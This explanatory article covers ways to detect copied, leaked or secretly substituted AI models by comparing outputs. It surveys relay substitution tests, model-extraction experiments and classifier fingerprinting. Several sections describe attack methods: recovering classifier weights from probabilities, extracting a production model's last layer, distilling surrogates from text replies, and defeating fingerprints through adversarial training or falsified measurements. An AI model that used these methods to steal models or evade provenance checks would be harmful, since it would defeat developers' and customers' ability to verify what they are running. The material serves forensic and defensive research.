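# Detecting Copied, Leaked or Substituted AI Models by Comparing Their Outputs with Reference Outputs

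## What is compared, and which questions a comparison can answer

Testers use output comparison to work out which AI model produced a set of answers when they cannot inspect the model itself. The tester sends inputs to a system of uncertain origin, called the suspect model, and compares its answers with reference outputs, which are answers or samples of answers from a model the tester can identify. A probe is an input chosen because the answer helps to tell models apart. When the concern is copying, the model that may have been copied is called the victim model.

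The method exists because most people use large models remotely. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a cloud company runs the model and customers pay per query to use it through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Customers can see the model's outputs through the API, but not its design or its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Each model has an endpoint, a network address where the provider answers requests for a model of that name. A customer who sends a request there has only the provider's word for which model replied.

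### What a hosted model returns

The simplest hosted models are classifiers, which sort inputs into fixed categories. A fraud classifier might return only a label ("fraud") or a probability for each category (0.93 fraud, 0.07 legitimate). Probabilities give a tester much more information, because two classifiers that assign the same label to every transaction can still assign different probabilities.

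A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software picks one. The temperature setting controls how random the pick is, and top_p limits it to the most likely tokens that together hold a given share of the probability. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, an API reference page, documents both settings and an option to return the log probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. A tester who has these log probabilities can see much of the distribution at each position, rather than only the token that was picked.

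Developers of frontier models are restricting access to probabilities and sampling settings. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, lists temperature, top_p and log probabilities as settings to remove from any request in which the model reasons before it answers, and users cannot switch off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra. On Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released in October 2026, a request that sets temperature or top_p can return an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. Someone testing an endpoint that should serve GPT-6 Astra therefore has only text to work with and cannot use any method that needs the suspect model's probabilities or a fixed temperature.

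### Why one prompt gives many answers

The main cause is the random choice of the next word. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Either "overcast" or "grey" would fit equally well, and a random number determines which one the model picks. After "2 + 2 =" there is only one good continuation, so the random number has almost no effect.

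Some variation in outputs remains even at temperature zero, when the software always takes the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces this variation to server load. Computers round when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of addition slightly changes the total. A server handles many customers' requests in one batch, whose size varies with traffic and can change the order in which the processor adds. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and every later token then depends on different preceding text.

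Thinking Machines ran one prompt, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times at temperature zero on the open-weight model Qwen3-235B. The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After the lab rewrote the arithmetic routines so that batch size no longer affected the output, all 1,000 runs were identical, but only whoever runs the server can make that change. OpenAI offered a seed setting for repeatable output on a best-effort basis, but has since deprecated it.

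After release, a provider can also change how a named model generates text. In November 2026 Anthropic listed three models already in use, including Claude Opus 4.7, that now produce text with a watermark, a statistical signal that a provider deliberately places in outputs. Anthropic's watermark uses a secret key and the preceding few words, instead of an arbitrary random number, to make low-stakes word choices. Readers should not notice the change, but a tester whose reference outputs date from October would be comparing two sampling procedures and would do better to collect new ones.

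### Four questions

The same model can give different outputs for the same prompt, so a single mismatch with the reference proves little. How much repeated matches or mismatches prove depends on what the tester wants to know.

A customer wants to know whether an endpoint serves the advertised model. The provider may have substituted a cheaper model or altered the advertised one, for instance by quantization (storing the weights at lower precision to save money) or fine-tuning (further training). The tester needs reference outputs from a trustworthy source, either the published weights or, if the developer hasn't released them, the developer's official endpoint. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) note in *Model Equality Testing* that a tester who wants to know whether an endpoint has changed can use its earlier outputs as the reference. Their test needs only text samples from the endpoint and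 the reference. The method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also requires the tester to run a copy of the reference model and read its token probabilities. According to the summary in *DiFR* (2025), the tester typically draws 100 completions from that local copy for each one bought from the endpoint.

Many endpoints belong to relays, services that pass requests on to a model someone else runs. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies this market, where the price gap between flagship and budget models gives relays an incentive to secretly substitute a cheaper model. A relay can also send only some requests to the cheaper model and the rest to the real one, which makes the substitution harder to detect. The tester needs only an official endpoint to compare with the relay's.

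A developer whose weights have leaked, or who published them under a licence, may want to know whether a suspect runs those weights under another name, possibly after fine-tuning. The developer still has the victim's weights and can compute reference outputs, including probabilities, for any probe at any time. The developer may also have secret probes, which are inputs that the model was trained to answer in an unusual way before its release. Someone with neither the weights nor secret probes can query the victim's endpoint and look for a fingerprint, a pattern of answers that identifies a model and its derivatives.

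A model can also get its behaviour from another model without sharing any of its weights. In model extraction, also called model stealing, someone queries the victim model many times and trains a new model on the replies. RAND's *Model Extraction* calls the result a "cloned or surrogate model", and Zhao and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean how closely it matches the victim. To find out whether a suspect model's developer trained it on the victim's outputs, a tester needs access to the victim's endpoint or a set of its saved answers. The tester also needs answers from models that had no contact with the victim, because even unrelated models give many of the same answers. If the victim's text was watermarked, whoever holds the key can look for traces of the watermark in the suspect's outputs.

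The word "proxy" can mean a service that passes queries and answers between a user and a model, or, as is often the case in machine learning, a substitute model trained to imitate another. A joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies from three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), uses it in the first sense, for a grey market of "transfer stations" that get around geographic restrictions. Calling the first a "relay" and the second a "surrogate" avoids confusion. The distinction affects what a tester should expect to see, because a faithful relay returns the victim's own answers, while a surrogate returns imitations that are good on some prompts and poor on others.

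Training a model on another model's outputs, usually called distillation, is ordinary practice. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of abusing it but still describes it as "widely used and legitimate". Laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. OpenAI also sold distillation as a service. Its *Model Distillation in the API* (2024) introduced tools for fine-tuning a small model, such as GPT-4o mini, on the outputs of a large one. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* states that the company is now winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users. NSA, CISA and FBI likewise accept distillation as a legitimate technique and object to companies that take outputs in breach of the provider's terms. Proof that a suspect model learned from a victim model therefore does not establish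 wrongdoing. That depends on what the suspect's developer was permitted to do, which comparing outputs cannot show.

A provider may instead want to know whether a client is extracting its model now. The surrogate may not exist yet, so the provider has no suspect model to probe and must examine its own records of queries and accounts. The victim model's weights and official endpoints are of little use for this. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Model Extraction Defence Testing*, heavy legitimate use is hard to distinguish from extraction. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges across the extraction campaigns of three laboratories combined.

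The question also determines whether matches or mismatches count against the suspect. Mismatches are evidence of substitution when a customer checks an endpoint, while matches are the evidence when a developer looks for stolen weights or unlicensed training. Matches are harder to calibrate. A tester can query the reference twice to learn how often an unsubstituted endpoint would disagree with it. But learning how often a model not derived from the developer's would still agree with it requires a good collection of such models, and the tester has to be right that none of them were derived from it.

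### The forms that reference outputs take

The Feynman prompt can illustrate all of them, with Qwen3-235B as the reference and some other endpoint as the suspect.

The tester could store one exact answer and require the suspect to reproduce it. If the stored answer were the most common of the 80 texts, an honest endpoint that behaved as in the experiment would fail 922 times in 1,000. If the tester compared only the birthplace, storing "Queens, New York", the same endpoint would fail 8 times in 1,000. Exact matching suits questions whose answer is a label or a short fact. Gao and colleagues object that checks at temperature zero confirm only that the most likely tokens agree and do not test the rest of the distribution.

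A set of acceptable answers would also include "New York City". The honest endpoint would then pass every time, but so would nearly any competent model, because Feynman's birthplace is well known. Fang and colleagues avoid this problem by using more obscure questions with numerical answers, and a rule for each subject area on what counts as a match. They keep the questions that the reference answers consistently and, where useful, those on which a cheaper model disagrees. Some of the consistent answers are wrong, and these can be especially useful. If the reference always gave 1871 as the birth year of a minor physicist born in 1874, a suspect that also answered 1871 would resemble the reference more than one that answered correctly.

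A sample from the distribution shows how often a model gives each reply. Suppose the suspect answers "Queens, New York" 600 times in 1,000 and "New York City" 400 times, while the reference split was 992 to 8. Both replies are acceptable and the most common one is the same in both samples, but chance cannot plausibly explain the difference in frequencies. Longer replies are rarely identical, so Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two replies have the same token. They then test whether replies from different sources are less similar than replies from the same source.

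To plant an answer, the developer must act before the model leaves its control. It might train the model to reply "Feynman was born in Reykjavik" when a certain meaningless string of letters is added to the Feynman prompt. The tester then sends the altered prompt and checks for that reply. An unrelated model is very unlikely to give it, so one match is stronger evidence than a hundred matches on the correct answer, Queens. The planted answer must stay secret and survive any changes the suspect's operator later makes to the model. The Alan Turing Institute lists removal as a known weakness of both fingerprints and watermarks. A watermark is also planted, but it is spread over many small word choices, which the owner checks with a key for the expected pattern. Anthropic applies it only where several words would serve equally well, so an answer about Feynman's birthplace would have almost no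 room for it.

### Null hypothesis, false alarms and power

An endpoint that serves the named model sometimes fails to match the reference outputs, and a substitute sometimes matches them, so testers treat the comparison as a statistical test. The null hypothesis is the innocent explanation that the test may reject, such as "this endpoint serves the named model". The false-alarm rate is the share of endpoints serving the named model that the test flags, and power is the share of real substitutions that it flags.

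Suppose a tester sends 20 probes, and the reference model, queried again, departs from its own stored answers 10 per cent of the time. An endpoint serving the reference model should then produce about 2 mismatches. The tester flags any endpoint with 5 or more. If the probes are independent, an endpoint serving the reference model has a 4.3 per cent chance of being flagged, which is the false-alarm rate. A cheaper model that departs from the stored answers on 40 per cent of probes has about a 95 per cent chance of being flagged, which is the test's power against this substitute. Raising the threshold to 6 cuts the false-alarm rate to 1.1 per cent but also lowers the power to 87 per cent.

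The assumed rates are realistic. Fang and colleagues selected probes for four reference models. Each reference model matched its own stored answers on 84 to 93 per cent of fresh queries, and the other models matched those answers on 44 to 79 per cent.

A test's power depends on the alternative it is measured against. If a relay sends a random half of its requests to the substitute, the expected mismatch rate drops to 25 per cent, and the rule of 5 in 20 detects the relay only 59 per cent of the time. With 100 probes and a threshold of 16 mismatches, power against the same relay rises to about 99 per cent, with a false-alarm rate of 4 per cent. Gao and colleagues fix their false-alarm rate at 5 per cent and report a median power of 77.4 per cent against quantized and watermarked models, using an average of 10 samples on each of 25 prompts.

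An endpoint that is not flagged could still be serving a substitute model. When the test of Fang and colleagues returns "same", it has found too few mismatches to exceed the reference's own noise, and a sufficiently similar substitute would get the same verdict. They prioritise a low false-alarm rate over the power to detect substitutes, because a false accusation harms an honest provider. A false-alarm rate of 4.3 per cent does not mean that a flagged endpoint is 95.7 per cent likely to be serving a substitute, since that probability also depends on how common substitution is.

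What counts as a failed test depends largely on how the tester words the null hypothesis. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* uses the null hypothesis that the endpoint behaves identically to the declared model, so an added instruction counts as a departure, just as a different model does. Fang and colleagues allow for the variation in system prompts, temperature and hosting that an honest relay might introduce. An endpoint that serves the right model behind an extra system prompt could therefore correctly fail the rank-based test and correctly pass theirs.

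## Copying experiments: what a surrogate takes over from its victim

A tester can recognise a copy from its outputs only if the copy has taken something from its victim that other models lack. Extraction experiments are the best evidence on this, because the experimenters know which model is the victim and which is the surrogate, and can measure how often the two agree. Some surrogates reproduced every answer their victim gave, while others did well on the same tests as rival copies but wrote nothing like the victim.

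### Calculating the weights from the answers

The closest copies came from the simplest models. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) copied small classifiers of the kind that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML then hosted for customers. These services returned a precise probability with each label, and such probabilities are enough to work out the weights of a logistic regression, a simple and widely used classifier.

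A logistic regression with two inputs, x1 and x2, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant b to get a score z, and turns the score into a probability p:

z = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Anyone who sees p can reverse the second step, since z = ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose the model returns 0.269 for the input (0, 0), 0.500 for (1, 0) and 0.731 for (0, 1). The corresponding scores are −1, 0 and 1. When both inputs are zero, the score is b, so b = −1. The second reply gives w1 + b = 0, so w1 = 1, and the third gives w2 + b = 1, so w2 = 2. The extractor now has the whole model and can predict its output for (1, 1), which is 0.881, without sending that query.

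A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to copy it, however much data the owner used to train it. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Their surrogates gave the victim's label on every tested input, and the probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion. Copying a small neural network with 2,225 unknowns took 11,125 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on 99.96 per cent of the test data. The team also copied models it had trained in its own accounts on Amazon and BigML, using 650 to 4,013 queries each, and these copies also matched on every tested input. When the team used only labels, without probabilities, it needed up to 100 times as many queries but still matched its victims on more than 99 per cent of possible inputs.

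A surrogate like this repeats the victim's mistakes as well as its correct answers, so almost any comparison of outputs would detect it, but could not show whether someone had calculated the weights or stolen the file.

The approach does not extend to large models. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) describes recovering the weights of networks with a single hidden layer, which required the victim's raw scores at very high numerical precision. To copy larger networks, extractors train a surrogate on the victim's answers, but the surrogate only approximates the victim.

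### Accuracy and fidelity

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two aims an extractor might have. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the surrogate gives the right answer. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the victim's answer, right or wrong. A surrogate with perfect fidelity on every possible input is "functionally equivalent" to the victim, even if its weights differ.

Suppose a victim model labels 100 photographs and gets 90 right. A surrogate that repeats all 100 labels has an accuracy of 90 per cent and a fidelity, or agreement with the victim, of 100 per cent. A surrogate that corrects the ten mistakes has an accuracy of 100 per cent but a fidelity of 90 per cent, and a tester looking for the victim's characteristic behaviour would find less of it in this surrogate.

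High fidelity is weak evidence of copying when the task has right answers. Two unrelated classifiers that are each right 90 per cent of the time must both be right, and therefore agree, on at least 80 per cent of inputs. In an experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, the victim was an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram photographs. The researchers had it label about 1.3 million public photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, and trained a surrogate on those labels. The surrogate's fidelity was 96.24 per cent on a lenient measure that considers the top five labels. The same kind of network trained on ImageNet's own labels, with no answers from the victim, reached 95.11 per cent, so copying added about one percentage point.

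Language models show a similar pattern in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which compares eleven models from four families on classification tasks. Models that gave the same answer often differed in which words of the input had led to it, and part of their agreement came from both being right.

Fidelity also has a limit below 100 per cent, because training involves chance. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained classifiers of clothing images on the same answers from a victim, changing only the random choices made in training. Fidelity was 93.4 per cent on ordinary test images, 67.1 per cent on images altered to cause errors, and 60.2 per cent on random noise. Fixing the random choices raised fidelity on ordinary images only to 93.7 per cent, because the graphics processors still introduced small differences. A tester can therefore expect a real copy to disagree with the victim on some ordinary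 inputs, and much more often on unusual ones.

### Ordinary and nonsensical questions

Unrelated models also disagree more on strange inputs, so such inputs help a tester only if they reduce agreement more between unrelated models than between a copy and its victim. *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019), an early study of language models, reports agreement figures for both. The researchers copied models built on BERT, a public language model that developers fine-tuned for particular tasks. They also started each copy from BERT, but had none of the victim's training data. They sent the victim strings of random words, or Wikipedia text with jumbled questions attached, and trained the copy on the replies.

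A surrogate trained on the victim's replies to Wikipedia text classified film reviews as positive or negative with 91.4 per cent accuracy, against the victim's 93.1. The queries cost about $62. When the victim returned only labels, without probabilities, the surrogate's accuracy was 91.3 per cent. On SQuAD, which tests whether a model can find the answer to a question in a passage, the surrogate scored 86.1 against the victim's 90.6, for an estimated $115. SQuAD scores here are F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

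Krishna and colleagues used the same scale to measure how much two models' answers overlapped. They also trained five models on the victim's original data, changing only the random seed, and measured how much those five agreed with one another.

| Questions | Surrogate and victim | Separately trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD questions | 86.6 | 90.4 |
| Jumbled questions on Wikipedia passages | 59.2 | 53.0 |
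| Random words | 50.5 | 41.2 |

On ordinary questions, the separately trained models agreed with one another more than the surrogate agreed with its victim. A tester who treated high agreement as proof of copying would have flagged the independent models rather than the surrogate. On nonsensical questions, the surrogate and its victim agreed more than the independent models did, by 6 points for jumbled questions and 9 for random words. Nonsensical questions seldom have a right answer, so agreement on them is more likely to come from copying.

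The gap might be smaller in practice, because each figure for nonsensical questions comes from a surrogate trained on the same kind of nonsense, and a tester would not know which questions an extractor had sent the victim. But the five comparison models shared all their training data, and models with less in common would probably agree less, which would widen the gap.

A surrogate can also pick up mistakes that the victim's owner planted. Krishna and colleagues had a victim give deliberately wrong answers to 0.1 per cent of queries on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. A surrogate trained on its replies repeated 52.8 per cent of the planted answers, and 87.2 per cent after longer training. A surrogate trained on unaltered replies gave the same wrong answers 2.8 per cent of the time. For this to work, the owner has to give some customers wrong answers and be able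 to query the surrogate later.

Much of a surrogate's ability comes from its starting model. When the extractor replaced BERT with XLNet, a stronger public model, and trained it on the same victim's replies, the SQuAD score rose from 86.1 to 89.2. A network without this kind of pretraining reached only 58.9. Two surrogates of one victim can therefore differ substantially, and a surrogate's outputs may resemble those of other models built on the same starting model more than they resemble the victim's.

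### One layer of a production model

*JudgeStealer* (2026) distinguishes copying a model's behaviour from recovering its components, such as weights or design details. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, working with OpenAI's permission, reported the best-known recovery of a component from a commercial language model in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

They recovered the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The internal state has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens. Models of the period typically had internal states of a few thousand numbers, while GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. The token scores therefore cannot all vary independently, and from enough of them the team could calculate the size of the internal state, called the model's width, and the last layer itself, up to a change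 of coordinates. They reconstructed the scores using log probabilities and logit bias, a setting that let users make chosen tokens more or less likely.

They extracted the last layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed these two widths and asked the researchers not to publish them. They estimated that extracting the full last layers of the GPT-3.5 Turbo versions would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do so.

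Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover more than one layer, and one layer cannot answer a prompt, so this attack does not produce a surrogate. It does show that outputs can reveal precise information about weights. A tester with the same access could measure a suspect model's width, and a width different from the victim's would be evidence that the suspect does not use an unmodified copy of the victim's weights. However, Carlini and colleagues also demonstrated a defence that falsifies this measurement, making a small model with a width of 768 appear to have a width of 1,024.

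After the researchers told OpenAI and Google about the attack, both companies changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. The paper's suggested defences include removing logit bias and refusing requests that combine it with log probabilities. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) reports that GPT-4 and Gemini return probabilities for up to 20 tokens and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service for five, while GPT-5 and Claude return none. An extractor who targets GPT-5 or Claude therefore has only text to work with, as a tester does.

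### Copying large models from text alone

MEA-Bench, a benchmark of extraction attacks and defences, measures what extractors can achieve with text. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, ran six published attacks against one victim, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Every surrogate started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model also from Meta. Each attack had 1,000 queries. Four of the attacks drew their queries from a shared pool. About 80 per cent of the pool was ordinary requests from chatbot users, and the rest was questions on mathematics, science, general knowledge and common sense.

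Accuracy is the average score on six standard tests. Fidelity has to be defined differently than for classifiers, because two long replies are almost never identical. The benchmark sends 3,000 open-ended prompts to both models and compares each pair of replies with BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how closely the words of two texts correspond in meaning. Identical texts score 1, and unrelated texts score around 0, sometimes below. A third measure, repetition, is the share of four-token sequences in a reply that repeat earlier ones.

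| Attack | What the surrogate learns from | Accuracy (%) | Fidelity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | The victim's full replies | 61.10 | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | Answers cut out of the victim's replies | 61.05 | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| LoRD | Full replies, compared with the surrogate's own attempts | 57.41 | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| SODA | Pairs in which the victim's reply counts as better than the surrogate's | 61.12 | 0.338 | 0.122 |
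| GAD | Feedback from a model that learns to tell the two apart | 55.80 | 0.148 | 0.563 |
| QEDKS | Full replies to generated questions and follow-ups | 59.10 | 0.349 | 0.119 |

Small gaps in this table mean little, because SeqKD's results differed in another of the benchmark's experiments with the same two models and the same number of queries. There, its accuracy was 58.29 per cent and its fidelity 0.374. SeqKD and Model Leeching have practically equal accuracy, but the gap between them in fidelity is far larger than this variation.

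The explanation is that the attacks keep different amounts of the victim's reply. If someone asks which gas plants absorb, the victim might spend two paragraphs on photosynthesis before answering carbon dioxide. SeqKD trains the surrogate on the whole reply. Model Leeching cleans the reply and extracts the answer, so the surrogate trains on something closer to "carbon dioxide" and gets no practice in writing as the victim does. The original Model Leeching attack was designed to copy a model's behaviour on a particular task, as *JudgeStealer* notes, so it had no need to keep the victim's prose.

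Model Leeching also uses a higher learning rate than SeqKD and makes two passes through the data instead of one. These differences alone cannot explain the lost resemblance, because QEDKS trains on full replies with the same learning rate and number of passes as Model Leeching and has the highest fidelity of the six.

The accuracy scores hardly reflect the change in writing. Five of the six tests are multiple-choice, and Liu and colleagues score them by checking which option the surrogate gives the highest probability, so it writes nothing. The sixth, GSM8K, is a set of school mathematics problems that the surrogate must work through in text. Model Leeching scored 77.5 per cent on it and SeqKD 84.8, perhaps because a surrogate trained on bare answers becomes less likely to write out its working.

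### How much came from the victim

SeqKD's fidelity of 0.337 is not a measure of what the surrogate inherited, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could already answer questions before the experiment, and Meta had trained it to do so in much the same style as its larger sibling. Liu and colleagues give no scores for it before extraction, but their results with smaller and larger numbers of queries give some indication of where it started. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, followed by fidelity.

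| Attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.70; 0.343 | 61.10; 0.337 | 60.54; 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.86; 0.344 | 61.12; 0.338 | 61.44; 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68; 0.337 | 61.05; 0.073 | 56.30; −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.88; 0.350 | 59.10; 0.349 | 57.69; 0.350 |

With 100 queries, the four attacks give nearly the same results. SeqKD adjusts the weights once for every 32 examples, so 100 queries allow at most four adjustments, which can hardly have changed the model. The figures in the first column are therefore probably close to those of the untouched 8B model. If so, most of the resemblance between SeqKD's surrogate and the victim predated the copying, and training on 1,000 replies did not increase it. Model Leeching's surrogate started with the same resemblance but lost it during training.

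A second pair of models in the benchmark supports the same conclusion. For its experiments on defences, MEA-Bench uses Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the victim and starts the surrogate from Qwen2.5-7B, which has not been trained to follow instructions. After SeqKD with 1,000 unprotected replies, the surrogate's fidelity was −0.019, so its replies resembled the victim's no more than unrelated text would. The two pairs differ in other ways too, but evidently a surrogate that doesn't sound like its victim before training can still sound unlike it after 1,000 examples.

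More queries did not reliably help. At 10,000 queries, the surrogates made by SeqKD and SODA had become repetitive, with 46 and 41 per cent of their four-token sequences repeating earlier ones, up from 12 per cent. This repetition made their text less like the victim's and probably explains most of the drop in fidelity. Their accuracy stayed about the same, again because most of the tests require no writing. Model Leeching's surrogate wrote even less like the victim than before and lost nearly five points of accuracy. QEDKS kept its fidelity but became slightly less accurate. Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to how each attack collects queries and what it trains on, but do not isolate a cause for the repetition.

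In 2019, Krishna and colleagues had found that scores rose more consistently with the number of queries. Their SQuAD surrogate scored 72.4 with about 8,800 queries, 86.1 with ten times as many and 89.4 with a hundred times as many. Each of those surrogates learned one narrow task, and every query was an example of it. The MEA-Bench queries cover the many kinds of requests that chatbot users make, so even 10,000 of them provide only a few examples of any one skill.

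### Manner without skill, and skill without manner

Early imitations of ChatGPT had the opposite fault to Model Leeching's surrogate, in that they picked up ChatGPT's confident tone and well-organised answers without its knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online and other public collections of its answers. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the surrogates' replies as equal to ChatGPT's or better, but they often missed errors. On tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the surrogates did no better than before the training, and sometimes worse, even with more imitation data.

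Narrow imitation worked much better. When Gudibande and colleagues trained a model on about 6,000 ChatGPT-generated questions and answers about Wikipedia facts, its accuracy on questions of that kind rose sharply towards ChatGPT's. Starting from a larger base model also helped more than adding conversations. The models are from 2023 and weak by current standards, so these results are of little use for predicting how far a stronger base model could get by imitation. But they show that a surrogate can acquire a style from far less data than broad knowledge would require.

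What a tester should compare therefore depends on what the extractor kept. Comparing wording might well have connected the ChatGPT imitations to ChatGPT, since they mainly copied its style. A surrogate trained on extracted answers would show little similarity in wording, even though every training example came from the victim. In the Llama experiment, similar wording would have been weak evidence that SeqKD's surrogate was a copy, because an 8B model that had never seen the victim's replies would probably have looked just as similar.

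If a surrogate has lost the victim's manner, the tester can compare the answers themselves, especially wrong or arbitrary ones. Krishna and colleagues' results with nonsensical questions and planted errors suggest that this can work when the extractor has sent tens of thousands of queries about a single task. It is less promising when 1,000 queries are spread over every subject. MEA-Bench's test for the victim's pattern of answers to multiple-choice questions did not reliably rank extracted models above unrelated ones.

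## Fingerprint tests on classifiers

Researchers developed most of the basic methods for recognising copied models using image classifiers, mainly between 2019 and 2022. Testers can compare two classifiers' labels exactly, and small classifiers take so little compute to train that experimenters can produce dozens of copies and dozens of unrelated models. Newer methods have surpassed the ones from those years, but researchers still use several of the older methods as baselines.

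Ordinary images make poor probes because accurate classifiers agree on most of them even when neither is a copy, as in the ImageNet experiment. *ModelDiff* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) therefore does not rely on ordinary images alone.

Images near a decision boundary, where a classifier's two highest-scoring labels are tied, are more useful than clear photographs. Two accurate classifiers must agree on clear photographs of cats and trucks, but the task hardly constrains how they label an image halfway between the two, so the label depends on accidents of training. Images that the victim gets wrong are useful for a similar reason. Each usually has several possible wrong labels, so two independently trained models that both get it wrong may still give different labels.

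### Searching for the boundary

Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *IPGuard*, start with an image that the victim labels i and pick another label, j, as the target. They then change the pixels in small steps to reduce this quantity to zero:

max(0, Zi − Zj + k) + max(0, Zt − Zi)

Zi and Zj are the victim's scores for the two labels, Zt is the highest score among all other labels, and k is a margin that the owner sets. Suppose the victim scores a photograph 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for truck, the target is truck, and k is 2. The quantity is then 6. If the changes bring the scores to 4 for cat, 3 for dog and 6 for truck, the quantity falls to zero and the search stops. The victim now labels the image a truck, with cat in second place.

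Choosing the margin k involves a trade-off. If k is small, a slight change to a stolen model's weights can flip the label, so the copy no longer matches. A large k means the victim model classifies the image as a truck so strongly that unrelated models may label it a truck too.

Cao and colleagues made 100 such probes per victim and measured how often a suspect gave the victim's label. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, they tested 15 copies of the victim that they had fine-tuned, partly retrained or pruned (shrunk by removing some of the weights). The copies matched the victim on 71 to 100 per cent of probes. None of 80 unrelated classifiers matched on more than 9 per cent, although 50 of them had the victim's design and differed only in their random starting weights.

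In this experiment, Cao and colleagues tested only copies that began with the victim's weights, not surrogates. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019) tested surrogates in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* and found that they gave the victim's label on 17.6 per cent of IPGuard probes, compared with 16.3 per cent for independent models. A surrogate evidently learns the general course of the victim's decision boundary without reproducing its details.

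### Images that fool only the victim and its copies

Lukas and colleagues designed probes for surrogates. They used adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a classifier mislabel them. Some adversarial examples fool many unrelated models, which makes them useless as evidence of copying. Lukas and colleagues call an example "conferrable" if it fools the victim and its surrogates, but not independent models. They score each candidate as follows:

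conferrability = (share of surrogates fooled) × (1 − share of independent models fooled)

An image's score is the share of surrogates it fools multiplied by the share of independent models it does not fool, so an image that fools 90 per cent of surrogates and 20 per cent of independent models scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. To calculate the score, the owner has to train both kinds of model. Lukas and colleagues trained 18 surrogates on the victim's labels and 18 independent models on the true labels, searched for images that fooled the surrogates but not the independent models, and kept those that scored at least 0.95.

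The separation was weaker on models not used in the search. With the smallest changes to the images, new surrogates gave the victim's wrong label 85 per cent of the time and new independent models did so 42 per cent of the time. Random guessing among ten labels would give 10 per cent. Lukas and colleagues attribute the 42 per cent partly to similar categories, since a model that misclassifies a cat is likely to label it a dog, and partly to shared training data. A tester who assumed that independent models match the victim only by chance would therefore wrongly identify many of them as copies.

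With a threshold set from trained models instead, the method had an AUC of 1.0, against 0.63 for IPGuard. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen copy scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated model, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An extractor could still defeat the test through adversarial training, which trains a model on altered images until such alterations stop fooling it. Surrogates trained this way gave the victim's label on only 15 per cent of the probes, but were as accurate as the victim on ordinary images.

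### Comparing how models react to a change

A tester can't match labels if the copy has a different list of labels, as when someone adapts a stolen classifier of everyday objects to identify flowers. Li and colleagues instead measure how far a model's output moves between an ordinary image and an altered version of it. Repeating this for many pairs of images gives a list of distances for each model, and the tester compares the victim's list with the suspect's.

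Suppose the victim's distances for three pairs are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, one suspect's are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and another's are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8. Li and colleagues compare the lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are in exact proportion. The first suspect scores 0.998 and the second 0.64. Typical scores vary between kinds of model, so the threshold is the highest score among a set of unrelated models.

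ModelDiff picked out the related pair from unrelated alternatives in 132 of 144 cases (91.7 per cent). In all 132, the copy had inherited weights or had been distilled into the same design using the victim's internal features. The 12 failures were the only cases in which a model of a different design had learned from the victim's outputs alone.

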